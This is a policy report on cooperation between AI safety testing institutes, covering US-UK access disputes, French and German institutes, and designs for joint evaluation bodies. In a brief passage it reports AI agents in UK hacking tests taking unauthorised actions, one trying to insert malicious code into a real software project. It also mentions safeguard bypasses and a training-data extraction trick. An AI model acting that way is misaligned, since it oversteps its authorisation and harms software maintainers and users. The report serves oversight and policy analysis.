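Some cooperation continued. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. The same month the British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad agreement that named the institutes as partners and mentioned staff exchanges. Washington suspended work on the deal in December.

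British parliamentarians had the opposite worry, that closeness to Washington would weaken Britain's other ties. In evidence published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the United States was a key ally but that he had also met ministers from Australia, France, Norway and elsewhere.

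It is hard to establish what remains of the 2024 memorandum. The published summary includes no end date or termination procedure, so the memorandum could fall out of use without either government announcing anything. British secrecy makes this harder. Narayan said in an answer that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but when an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given early access to their latest models, Narayan declined to give "a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The two reports of 2024 are still the memorandum's clearest public product.

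### The access dispute of 2026

Britain had good access to American models in the spring of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, UK AISI published tests in April of Anthropic's Mythos preview, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. A minister confirmed in the House of Lords that the institute had also tested Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5, before Anthropic released them in June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same debate a peer complained that the testers had found ways round the guardrails and that Anthropic had released the models regardless, and the minister did not dispute this.

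On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone. The company later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The European Union had just received an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Washington lifted the ban on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide, while Mythos 5 went back only to American organisations that the government had approved.

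Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

These restrictions applied to customers, and government testers seem to have kept their access at first. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that UK AISI was receiving recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Later that month the institute ran 122 hacking tests with internet access, and in ten of them Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. The episode may have made American officials warier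 of sharing models abroad, though they later gave a different reason.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations had received it (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Cabinet Office responded that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

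On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had tested them. The purpose was to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Anyone can query a model once it is on sale, so the request mattered mainly for early access and for versions without the usual safeguards.

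The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited lobbying by Narayan. Only some of this story is on the record:

| Event | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release | Minister in the House of Lords | Confirmed |
| Washington barred foreign users in June | Commerce Department directive and Anthropic's statements | Confirmed |
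| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | *Financial Times* report, which the institute's director acknowledged | Confirmed |
| The White House asked companies to make Britain wait | An unnamed American official and an unnamed British one | Probable |
| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Inference by reporters | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI held back its September models | None, as the company declined to comment | Unknown |
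| The White House dropped the request | Telegraph report | Probable |

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported both the British official's confirmation and the director's acknowledgement. Butcher wrote that the White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. The request may well be older than the reports, as the American official's remark about policy implies. If so, it is odd that British testers received GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos 5.1 in the same week. The companies may have read the policy differently, or Washington may have been stricter about the model with fewer safeguards.

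An American request to test models first can have much the same effect as a ban. An American executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days of government testing before release. Suppose a developer makes a model available 30 days before launch. If both governments start at once, each has 30 days. If the Americans test alone for the first 25, the British have five, which is less than the one to two weeks that UK AISI once estimated for even a light, automated round. Britain would keep its full 30 days only if the developer delayed the launch.

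Commentators drew opposite lessons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than another two years was "unserious", because Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thought the United States lost out too, since UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI. That is probably the best reason to expect access to continue, because shutting out the British would also deprive American officials of a second opinion from a larger team.

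The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make testing compulsory, and Narayan has not ruled out legislation. A British law could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not make the US government let an American company hand the model over. If Britain required a company to submit its model and the US government ordered it not to share the model, the company could satisfy both governments by staying out of the British market.

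### The agreements with Canada and Germany

Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists common security standards, more information sharing, and regular technical exchanges about models and how to test them. The two countries will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This gives them an advantage over new partners, because the rules for handling secrets already exist.

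Britain and Germany issued their own joint statement in 2026, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The two countries will share best practice on evaluation, align research priorities and exchange expertise. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the cooperation respects the powers of the EU's AI Office. Germany therefore cooperates with Britain on almost the same terms as with France, and Britain has tested far more models than France has.

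| | UK-US, 2024 | UK-Canada, 2026 | UK-Germany, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | At least one joint test of a public model | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations | Sharing best practice |
| Staff | Explore exchanges | "Exploring" exchanges | Collaboration between teams, no exchanges named |
| Information | Within laws and contracts | Regular exchanges, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Exchange of knowledge and expertise |
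| Money | None | None | None |
| Joint body | None | None | None |
| Rules for disputes | None | None | None |

In 2024, Britain and Canada promised routes for secondments. The renewed text two years later refers to "exploring" staff exchanges, which probably means that few people have moved, though governments do not always publish secondments. An exchange takes a scarce tester away from an institute for months, and in these texts governments offer to explore exchanges rather than commit to a number of posts.

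The partners do fund specific projects together. Narayan told the human rights committee about a fund for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend) that Britain supports with partner countries. Canada's institute is among the backers. A research fund suits this kind of cooperation because each grant is useful on its own, and the other governments can continue if one leaves.

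### The international network

The widest of these arrangements is a network of institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany had no institute then and took part only through the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

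The network's most useful work has been a series of joint tests, and its main findings are about the tests themselves. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, in which several teams ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Small differences in how each team set up a test changed the scores. The second exercise covered ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. It also found that AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones, so people still had to check the grading. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private data, and Britain led the work on hacking. The results again depended on settings, such as how many attempts an agent was allowed.

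These findings are modest but practical, because before France can accept a German test result, or Germany a French one, both have to know how much of any difference in results comes from the model and how much from the testers. In the first two exercises, the institutes used models with freely downloadable weights, so they did not need permission from any company or from Washington. However, these were not the most capable models available.

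### What cheap agreements could not protect

The UK-US memorandum survived a change of governing party in both countries, the renaming of both institutes and a public dispute. Its survival is weak evidence that it works, because neither government had to fund it, commitments worded as "intend to" are hard to break, and nobody gains by ending such an agreement. Of the five checks for durability, it passes the one on a change of government, the one on joint funding does not apply, and it may pass the one on a serious dispute if British access has resumed.

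Low cost is only part of the explanation. The institutes produced two pre-release tests within nine months, faster than any Franco-German programme reached a result. Existing contacts may also have helped Narayan get the request withdrawn within about two and a half weeks of the first report, whereas ENISA needed months to get an older model. These agreements seem to work well while every party wants the same thing but offer little when one changes its mind.

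The memorandum gave Britain no right to be warned, to hear the reasons or to demand talks. The Franco-German export agreement, though not very strict, provides for all three when a partner objects to a sale. With similar rules, officials in London might have learned of the policy before reading about it in Politico, though they could not have overruled the White House.

France and Germany cannot write such rules for Washington, and testing together would expose them to a risk that Britain, acting alone, does not face. According to Chatham House, the G7 has discussed a scheme that would give only certain "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. If Washington admitted only one of the two countries, that country would have models it could not legally show the other. Two governments that plan to test together would need to decide in advance whether one may accept such an offer alone.

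## French and German AI safety bodies

Any joint testing would involve two young, loosely structured institutes. France's INESIA has no legal existence apart from its member bodies. Germany's DE-AISI is drawing its first staff from two existing agencies while ministers decide what it should become. The clause that ministers approved at Brühl therefore links two partnerships, each with its own internal negotiations.

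### INESIA and its four members

France opened INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted a world AI summit in Paris. Its four members are LNE (2025), the national measurement and testing laboratory; the cybersecurity agency ANSSI; the research institute Inria; and PEReN, a team of government data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms. LNE brought more than 15 years of experience and over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems. Testing whether a robot works as specified differs from testing whether a general-purpose model could help someone attack a power grid, but both need repeatable measurements.

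The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, leads INESIA. The government created no new legal entity, so INESIA, unlike the Franco-German laboratory at Saint-Louis, cannot employ people or sign contracts in its own name. Its members employ the people who do its work, so its size is hard to state. This arrangement is quick to set up, and nobody has to change employer. But a developer that wants a confidentiality agreement has to work out which member will sign and whose staff the agreement covers.

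INESIA published its first output on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after it opened, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The British institute published two reports on pre-release tests with the Americans within about 13 months of opening. Boursorama presents the French effort as an attempt to gain influence in AI safety by a country far behind the United States and China in building models. If that is right, French ministers may be reluctant to let a joint body take credit for INESIA's work.

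INESIA has focused mainly on national security so far. Marchive (2026), in *IA et sécurité*, reports that it has set out a structured analysis of the risks from advanced AI, including faster automated attacks. The institute also held a scientific day to present its work on how AI affects the security of critical information systems, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*.

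Three of the four members also released a tool called PANAME on 7 December, together with the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, describes it as free, open-source software that attacks a model to see whether it has memorised personal data. ChatGPT, for example, once reproduced some of its training data when asked to repeat the word "poem". PANAME is useful, and German testers can download it without any agreement between governments. But most AI safety institutes study dangers far removed from privacy, and German industry does not want DE-AISI to work on privacy.

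### DE-AISI and its open questions

Germany's National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers under the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to establish a central body to analyse powerful AI models and advise the government on them, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026). Germany had promised in Seoul two years earlier to support the development of such institutes.

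DE-AISI began as what the government called a virtual institution. Its core draws on staff at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. According to Pralle and colleagues, BSI covers security and BNetzA covers safety. Roughly, security work deals with people who attack or misuse a model, and safety work deals with unintended harm caused by a model. An AI agent that breaks into a computer while doing an ordinary task falls under both, so the two agencies will have to decide many cases together.

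The scope of the permanent institute is unsettled. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind. The digital ministry has since announced a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. It also wants the institute to assess the opportunities that advanced models offer, and to pass security findings on to companies and civil society. Assessing opportunities as well as testing for dangers could leave the institute with two audiences that want different things from it.

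Germany has not settled the institute's legal form, pay or location either. Pralle and colleagues discuss making it a GmbH, a limited company owned by the federal government. A company could hire faster than a ministry and sign its own contracts. It would still need the exemption Bitkom has requested from the federal pay rule.

Interest groups have also argued that the institute should be clearly separate from regulators such as BNetzA and BSI, because developers share more with an organisation that cannot punish them. Germany has instead started with a core drawn from those two agencies. BSI has clarified that DE-AISI will not regulate or supervise the market. Even developers who believe this may hesitate to give an unreleased model to someone who works for a regulator and may return to other duties there.

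The most detailed funding plan comes from the industry association Bitkom. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* proposes at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, or at least €325 million over five years. The government would release the money in stages as the institute hired leading experts. Bitkom based these figures on UK AISI, which it says has more than 250 staff and a budget of over €76 million, or about €300,000 per employee including all costs.

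Inria has launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That is 18% of what Bitkom wants for DE-AISI in a normal year. The programme is not INESIA's whole budget, since the members also pay their own staff, and Bitkom's figure is a request rather than a German budget. But if Germany did spend on that scale and France did not, equal shares in a joint body would be hard to arrange.

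Bitkom wants the institute to concentrate on hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI systems and mass manipulation. It does not want the institute to cover employment, consumer protection, data protection or ethics. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, which have an obvious interest in an institute that cannot regulate them. Its argument about access is still sound, since companies give UK AISI access to their models partly because they learn from competent testers.

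### How well the two institutes match

| | INESIA | DE-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 31 January 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
| Political lead | SGDSN, for the prime minister | National Security Council took the decision, digital ministry announces the plans |
| Staff drawn from | ANSSI, Inria, PEReN, LNE | BSI and BNetzA |
| Own legal form | None | None yet, federal company proposed |
| Main subject so far | National security and evaluation methods | Security and safety of advanced models |
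| Power to regulate | None | None |
| Legal right to unreleased models | None | None |

The two governments describe their work as cooperation between two institutes, though it involves four French organisations and a German core of two, which makes eight possible cross-border pairs. Only ANSSI and BSI are a natural match, since both are national cybersecurity agencies. PEReN helps regulators but, unlike BNetzA, is not one itself. LNE has no counterpart in the German core, and Inria's usual German partner in AI research, DFKI, is outside it.

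Cybersecurity is the easiest area in which to start, although it is where each government has the most secrets to protect. In basic research, Inria's German partner is DFKI, which is not part of DE-AISI. Germany could solve this cheaply by giving DFKI a role in DE-AISI, or by letting the two institutes commission joint work from Inria and DFKI.

### The agreement of July 2026

In three sentences on AI safety, the Franco-German Ministerial Council promised an exchange of best practices and expertise, "future collaboration" between the institutes, deeper "institutional cooperation" and a contribution to European efforts.

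Two institutes can share best practices and expertise without showing each other anything sensitive. The ministers did not mention test results, models or incidents. They set no date, put nobody in charge and required no progress report. "Institutional cooperation" could mean an eventual joint body or just more meetings, and the "European efforts" could be those of the EU's AI Office, the international network of institutes or something else.

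The ministers could have been more specific and given the AI institutes a first joint task, even though DE-AISI did not formally exist yet. In the same document, they agreed on a roadmap between SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, and a future French equivalent, and announced that the two would run joint challenges.

The passage's position may reflect the ministers' priorities. It appears in the chapter on society, directly before a passage on protecting minors online. The ministers dealt with frontier AI in the chapter on competitiveness, which mentions neither safety institute.

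France and Germany also issued a separate joint statement that day on AI safety and development. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that some projects to advance a shared voice in the global AI market were already under way, and that the partnership would complement EU and UN frameworks. Under this deal, the two institutes will work with both countries' ministries, including the German digital ministry, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. Involving ministries makes funding and political attention more likely, but it also adds people who have to agree. A shared voice in the market is also a commercial aim that has little to do with finding faults in models.

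### Two declarations, one signature each

After that, each government acted separately in public. On 21 September Merz and 21 other leaders and ministers signed a call for stronger oversight of frontier AI, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and support verification.

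No French leader was on the first list of signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible because Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had signed, but cautioned that a missing signature does not mean opposition.

Macron then held his own meeting at the Élysée on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan. Germany is not among them, although the German company Black Forest Labs signed, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

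The Paris signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository of testing methods and results. These are the things INESIA and DE-AISI could most easily do together, but only one of their governments has promised to do them.

The content alone does not easily explain the missing signatures. The Paris text refers approvingly to the September call, and five governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both. The one real difference is that the September signatories wanted mandatory tests, while the developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth. France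 may have preferred a milder text that companies would sign, or each government may simply have paid more attention to initiatives it had helped shape. Either way, the two governments did not coordinate their positions on AI safety, four months after promising to work more closely on it.

### The research network and the binational centre

France and Germany announced joint AI research before they had safety institutes. On 16 October 2019, the day Macron announced the arms export deal in Toulouse, the two governments signed a declaration on a French-German AI Research and Innovation Network. According to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Annexes de la feuille de route* (2025), they meant to build it by strengthening existing cooperation, so they did not plan a new institute. By April 2020 the two research ministers had signed a Joint Declaration of Intent for the network,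 as the German machine learning centre ML2R reported in *Deutschland und Frankreich unterzeichnen Joint Declaration of Intent* (2020). Katharina Morik, who coordinated the German side's work with the French AI centres, did much to shape the declaration.

The network seems to have faded without anyone closing it, as the theory predicts for exchanges between national bodies. The ministry's annexes cite the 2019 declaration as evidence of strong cooperation. In their passage on technology in July 2026, the ministers praised joint research by DFKI and Inria but did not mention the network. The omission is weak evidence of failure, because projects that began under the network may have continued under other names.

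DFKI and Inria took a more definite step in June 2026, when they signed up to their French-German Center on AI. Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, said it was "moving beyond mere declarations of intent", according to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The partners planned to start setting up offices in July and launch the first programmes in late 2026. They also want to exchange researchers, hold summer schools, create cross-border career paths, and run a think tank that advises on regulation, ethics and standards.

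The centre's "Project Factory" is supposed to turn joint research into prototypes and software, and outside research groups and public authorities can join it. Companies will get direct access to projects in manufacturing, health and mobility. DFKI announced no budget for these plans.

The centre is more of a joint body than INESIA or DE-AISI, but its main purpose is to make European AI more competitive. Dorothee Bär, the German research minister, said it would also do joint research on secure and trustworthy AI. That could help both safety institutes, especially through Inria, which belongs to both INESIA and the centre. Like research at Saint-Louis, the centre's work stops at the prototype. But Saint-Louis passes its results to two defence ministries, while the centre wants companies to bring its products to market quickly. This may cause trouble later, when the partners have to settle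 which firms get the work and who owns the software.

### Building models and buying them

The European Frontier AI initiative is a plan to strengthen Europe's ability to develop the most capable models. In July the two governments promised to support it with computing power, talent, research and investment. They said they would set up the organisations to carry it forward "in the very short term" and expected a third EU country to join before the end of the summer. They did not announce a sum of money or a site for any facility.

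This plan is more like the joint fighter than a testing institute. A frontier model is expensive, and the partners would have to choose where to put the data centre, which companies lead, and who may license the result. They could ease these disputes by funding several teams or by releasing the weights so that every partner could use the model. The two AI projects should still not depend on each other. If one agreement covered both, a dispute over who builds the model could stop the work on testing. The fighter and the tank became linked in a similar way.

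Both governments have also planned to work with Mistral as a supplier. In November 2025 they set out a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP, under a board that the responsible ministers of both countries would chair. Germany's digital ministry, BMDS, expected a binding framework agreement by mid-2026. The ministers' July 2026 passages on AI and on modernising government do not mention it.

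This partnership makes it harder for the institutes to judge Mistral's models impartially. If INESIA and DE-AISI found a serious fault in a Mistral model, they would report it to ministers who had chosen the company as a partner. Germany's digital ministry is involved in both the partnership and DE-AISI, whose plans it announces. Two institutes may handle this better than one, since the German testers have less reason to protect a French company, though SAP gives Berlin its own interest.

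### Access to models and the EU AI Office

Both institutes depend on the goodwill of developers and, for American models, of Washington. The G7 leaders discussed the "trusted partner" scheme at their summit in Evian in June 2026, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. As G7 members, France and Germany both have a reasonable chance of joining. The companies' promise in Paris may help a little. They did not limit it to institutes in the signatory countries, so DE-AISI could invoke it too, but they agreed only to what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The promise therefore does not commit a company to start giving models to French or German testers.

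The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The German government says DE-AISI will complement this work, with a scientific mandate and no enforcement powers.

The overlap is large in practice. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these developers singles out four dangers: hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bitkom's list for DE-AISI is almost identical. A developer could receive requests from the AI Office, INESIA and DE-AISI to test the same model for the same dangers. With only days before a release, it would probably favour the AI Office, which can fine it.

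There is still a good case for national institutes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and intelligence services are more willing to share classified information with a national body than with an EU one. DE-AISI could use such information to judge whether a model's hacking ability threatens a particular German network, which is not the AI Office's job. It is harder to decide whether the institutes should pass their results to the AI Office. If they do, a developer that lent a model voluntarily may have supplied evidence against itself, but if they don't, the regulator may approve a model that two governments know to be dangerous.

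### The French election of 2027

France will elect a new president in spring 2027, and Macron cannot stand again after two consecutive terms. INESIA has already lasted through a change of minister, since Clara Chappaz announced it and Anne Le Hénanff held the AI portfolio by September 2026, but not a change of president. The SGDSN and INESIA's four members are fairly safe because they are permanent bodies with other work to do. The INESIA name is less secure, because a new government could reorganise the institute without dissolving a legal entity. It could just as easily strengthen the institute.

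The July agreement is more vulnerable to political change than either institute. A French president with little interest in working with Germany could weaken it without cancelling it, by no longer encouraging the exchanges. Germany may also be busy with its own institute if it is choosing a legal form and changing the pay rules in 2027. The two sides had only about nine months between the agreement and the election to make the exchanges routine.

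## Designs for a jointly run AI evaluation or research body

Governments and researchers have proposed joint AI safety efforts ranging in size from an exchange between INESIA and DE-AISI to a European laboratory that would cost at least €30 billion in its first three years. Only some of these proposals would work with two members.

### What governments and researchers have proposed

Joint testing has been tried the most, including in the British and American tests of 2024 and the exercises of the international network. A further step would be mutual recognition, in which each institute accepts the other's results instead of repeating the test. If France and Germany both wanted reports on the same ten models, each could test five and use the other's findings on the rest. None of Britain's three agreements provides for mutual recognition. Two states can set up either arrangement, and others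 can join later.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked what even hostile states could safely work on together. They looked for four dangers. Joint research might advance risky capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other strategic technology, or give a partner the chance to plant a flaw. They judged two areas fairly safe:

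- Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used for training. The inspectors check something that both sides already know about, so they need to learn little else. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way, since its members flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.
- Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as an agreed meaning of "AI incident". Writing them mostly records common knowledge, although states sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own firms.

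Bucknall and colleagues judged that cooperation would be harder on shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. A shared computing cluster can train dangerous systems as well as study them. Good evaluations use techniques that draw out a model's full ability, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Tests of a model's hacking ability may also reveal what a state knows about weak points in its networks. The researchers based these judgements on argument and historical examples, without data on actual leaks, and they did not advise against cooperation in these areas.

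The ranking probably changes for two allies. France has little reason to fear that a better German model would threaten it, which removes one of the main objections to joint evaluation. Protecting secrets remains a concern, especially when evaluating hacking capabilities.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an official US-China dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The previous dialogue, in Geneva, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

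The new US-China AI dialogue first met in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel and hold the next round of talks by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence".

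Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China talks would also cover how to assess models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The two governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. France and Germany promised each other almost exactly the same thing at Brühl. A week after Bessent spoke, neither the U.S. nor China had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

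Keeping chips out of the proposal was sensible, because they had spoiled the Geneva meeting. Holding the talks inside the trade consultations was riskier, since a quarrel over tariffs could now stop them. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that unrelated issues derailed some past efforts and that others turned into exchanges of grievances. An unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has lasted through several bad periods, which Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes to mutual interest rather than trust. Asked whether the intergovernmental dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, China's foreign ministry answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

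### A CERN for AI

Some Europeans want an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has backed the idea. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes an institution that would both build and study trustworthy general-purpose models, at an estimated cost of €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

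Two states could hardly fund the blueprint alone. Each would owe €15 billion to €17.5 billion, or €5 billion to €6 billion a year, at least 17 times what each partner paid annually under the joint fighter's largest contract. The blueprint therefore starts with EU and neighbouring states, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. AI chips last about four years, so the members would soon have to pay much of the cost again.

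The voting rules are also designed for many members. Members' votes would partly reflect what they paid, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. With two equal members, any supermajority gives each of them a veto. The plan allows for expelling a member that leaks technology or obstructs the work, but expelling one of two members would end the institution. Other parts of the plan would suit two governments better. A representative of the European Commission could break ties, and a single executive director could choose and overrule the other directors.

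Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form, mainly because a new intergovernmental organisation would take too long to set up. Their example is EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, which began work ten months after it was proposed. It then had trouble recruiting, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to hiring rules that EuroHPC chose for itself.

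The Science Business viewpoint *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's own plans fall short and that CERN is a proven model. But CERN's findings are free to everyone, while the AI version would license some of its models and share the revenue among states and companies. That would bring back the quarrel over dividing proceeds, which physics has largely avoided. In a submission to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations suggested that RAISE, a planned EU resource for AI in science, could supply the research half. That half would be cheaper and much easier to share.

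### Seven conditions

Experience with weapons programmes, laboratories and testing agreements suggests seven conditions for a lasting joint AI body, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported condition for a joint body is that it produces something the partners don't have to divide. The laboratory at Saint-Louis (ISL) kept working on guns through every failed attempt at a common tank. Secure access to whatever the body cannot make itself is nearly as well supported as a condition. France and Germany had to accept American terms to launch their Symphonie satellites, and British AI testers have had to wait for the US government.

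The evidence for multi-year funding is also solid. The partners in the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) plan their reactor's finances up to 2033, whereas Britain's joint weapons programmes lost years waiting for partners to commit or find money. The body also needs a way to admit new members on terms agreed in advance. Rheinmetall's late arrival upset the division of work on the joint tank, but smaller countries have joined ILL as paying users without causing problems for its owners.

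The case for a single technical lead is mixed. Euromissile was a company of equals and ISL has two directors, but in both the partners had settled who decided what. They had not done so on the joint fighter. A joint AI body probably needs both governments to accept who has the final say on technical questions.

ISL, ILL and ABACC all have a treaty or convention behind them. This may be partly because governments seldom ratify treaties for projects they expect to drop. A legally binding text still gives a partner rights that Britain lacked when Washington restricted its testers. Exit terms have the weakest statistical support, since Debre and Dijkstra found no link between such clauses and survival. Two governments still need them to settle who keeps the tests, the staff and the secrets.

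### Four designs compared

| Condition | Linked national institutes | Joint test programme | Binational research institute | Binational inspection agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or statute | No, a ministerial text | A contract is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-year money | Only each state's own | Yes, for a fixed term | Yes | Yes, but little |
| One technical lead | No | One for each set of tests | A director | A head, alternating by country |
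| Output need not be divided | Yes | Yes | Mostly, apart from patents and jobs | Yes, but it may accuse an owner |
| Exit terms | Leaving costs nothing | Both keep copies | Notice and closing costs | Leaving looks suspicious |
| Secured access to models | Each asks for itself | Not needed for open weights | Needed for the newest models | Needs a right of entry |
| Route for new members | Easy | Easy | Possible with tiers | Hard, as checks are mutual |

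Linked institutes do badly on the conditions for a lasting joint body because they don't create one. They are still the right place to start, since France and Germany can exchange methods next month without a vote in either parliament. Such links are easily neglected, but a modest requirement to compare results each quarter and publish a report each year would reduce that risk.

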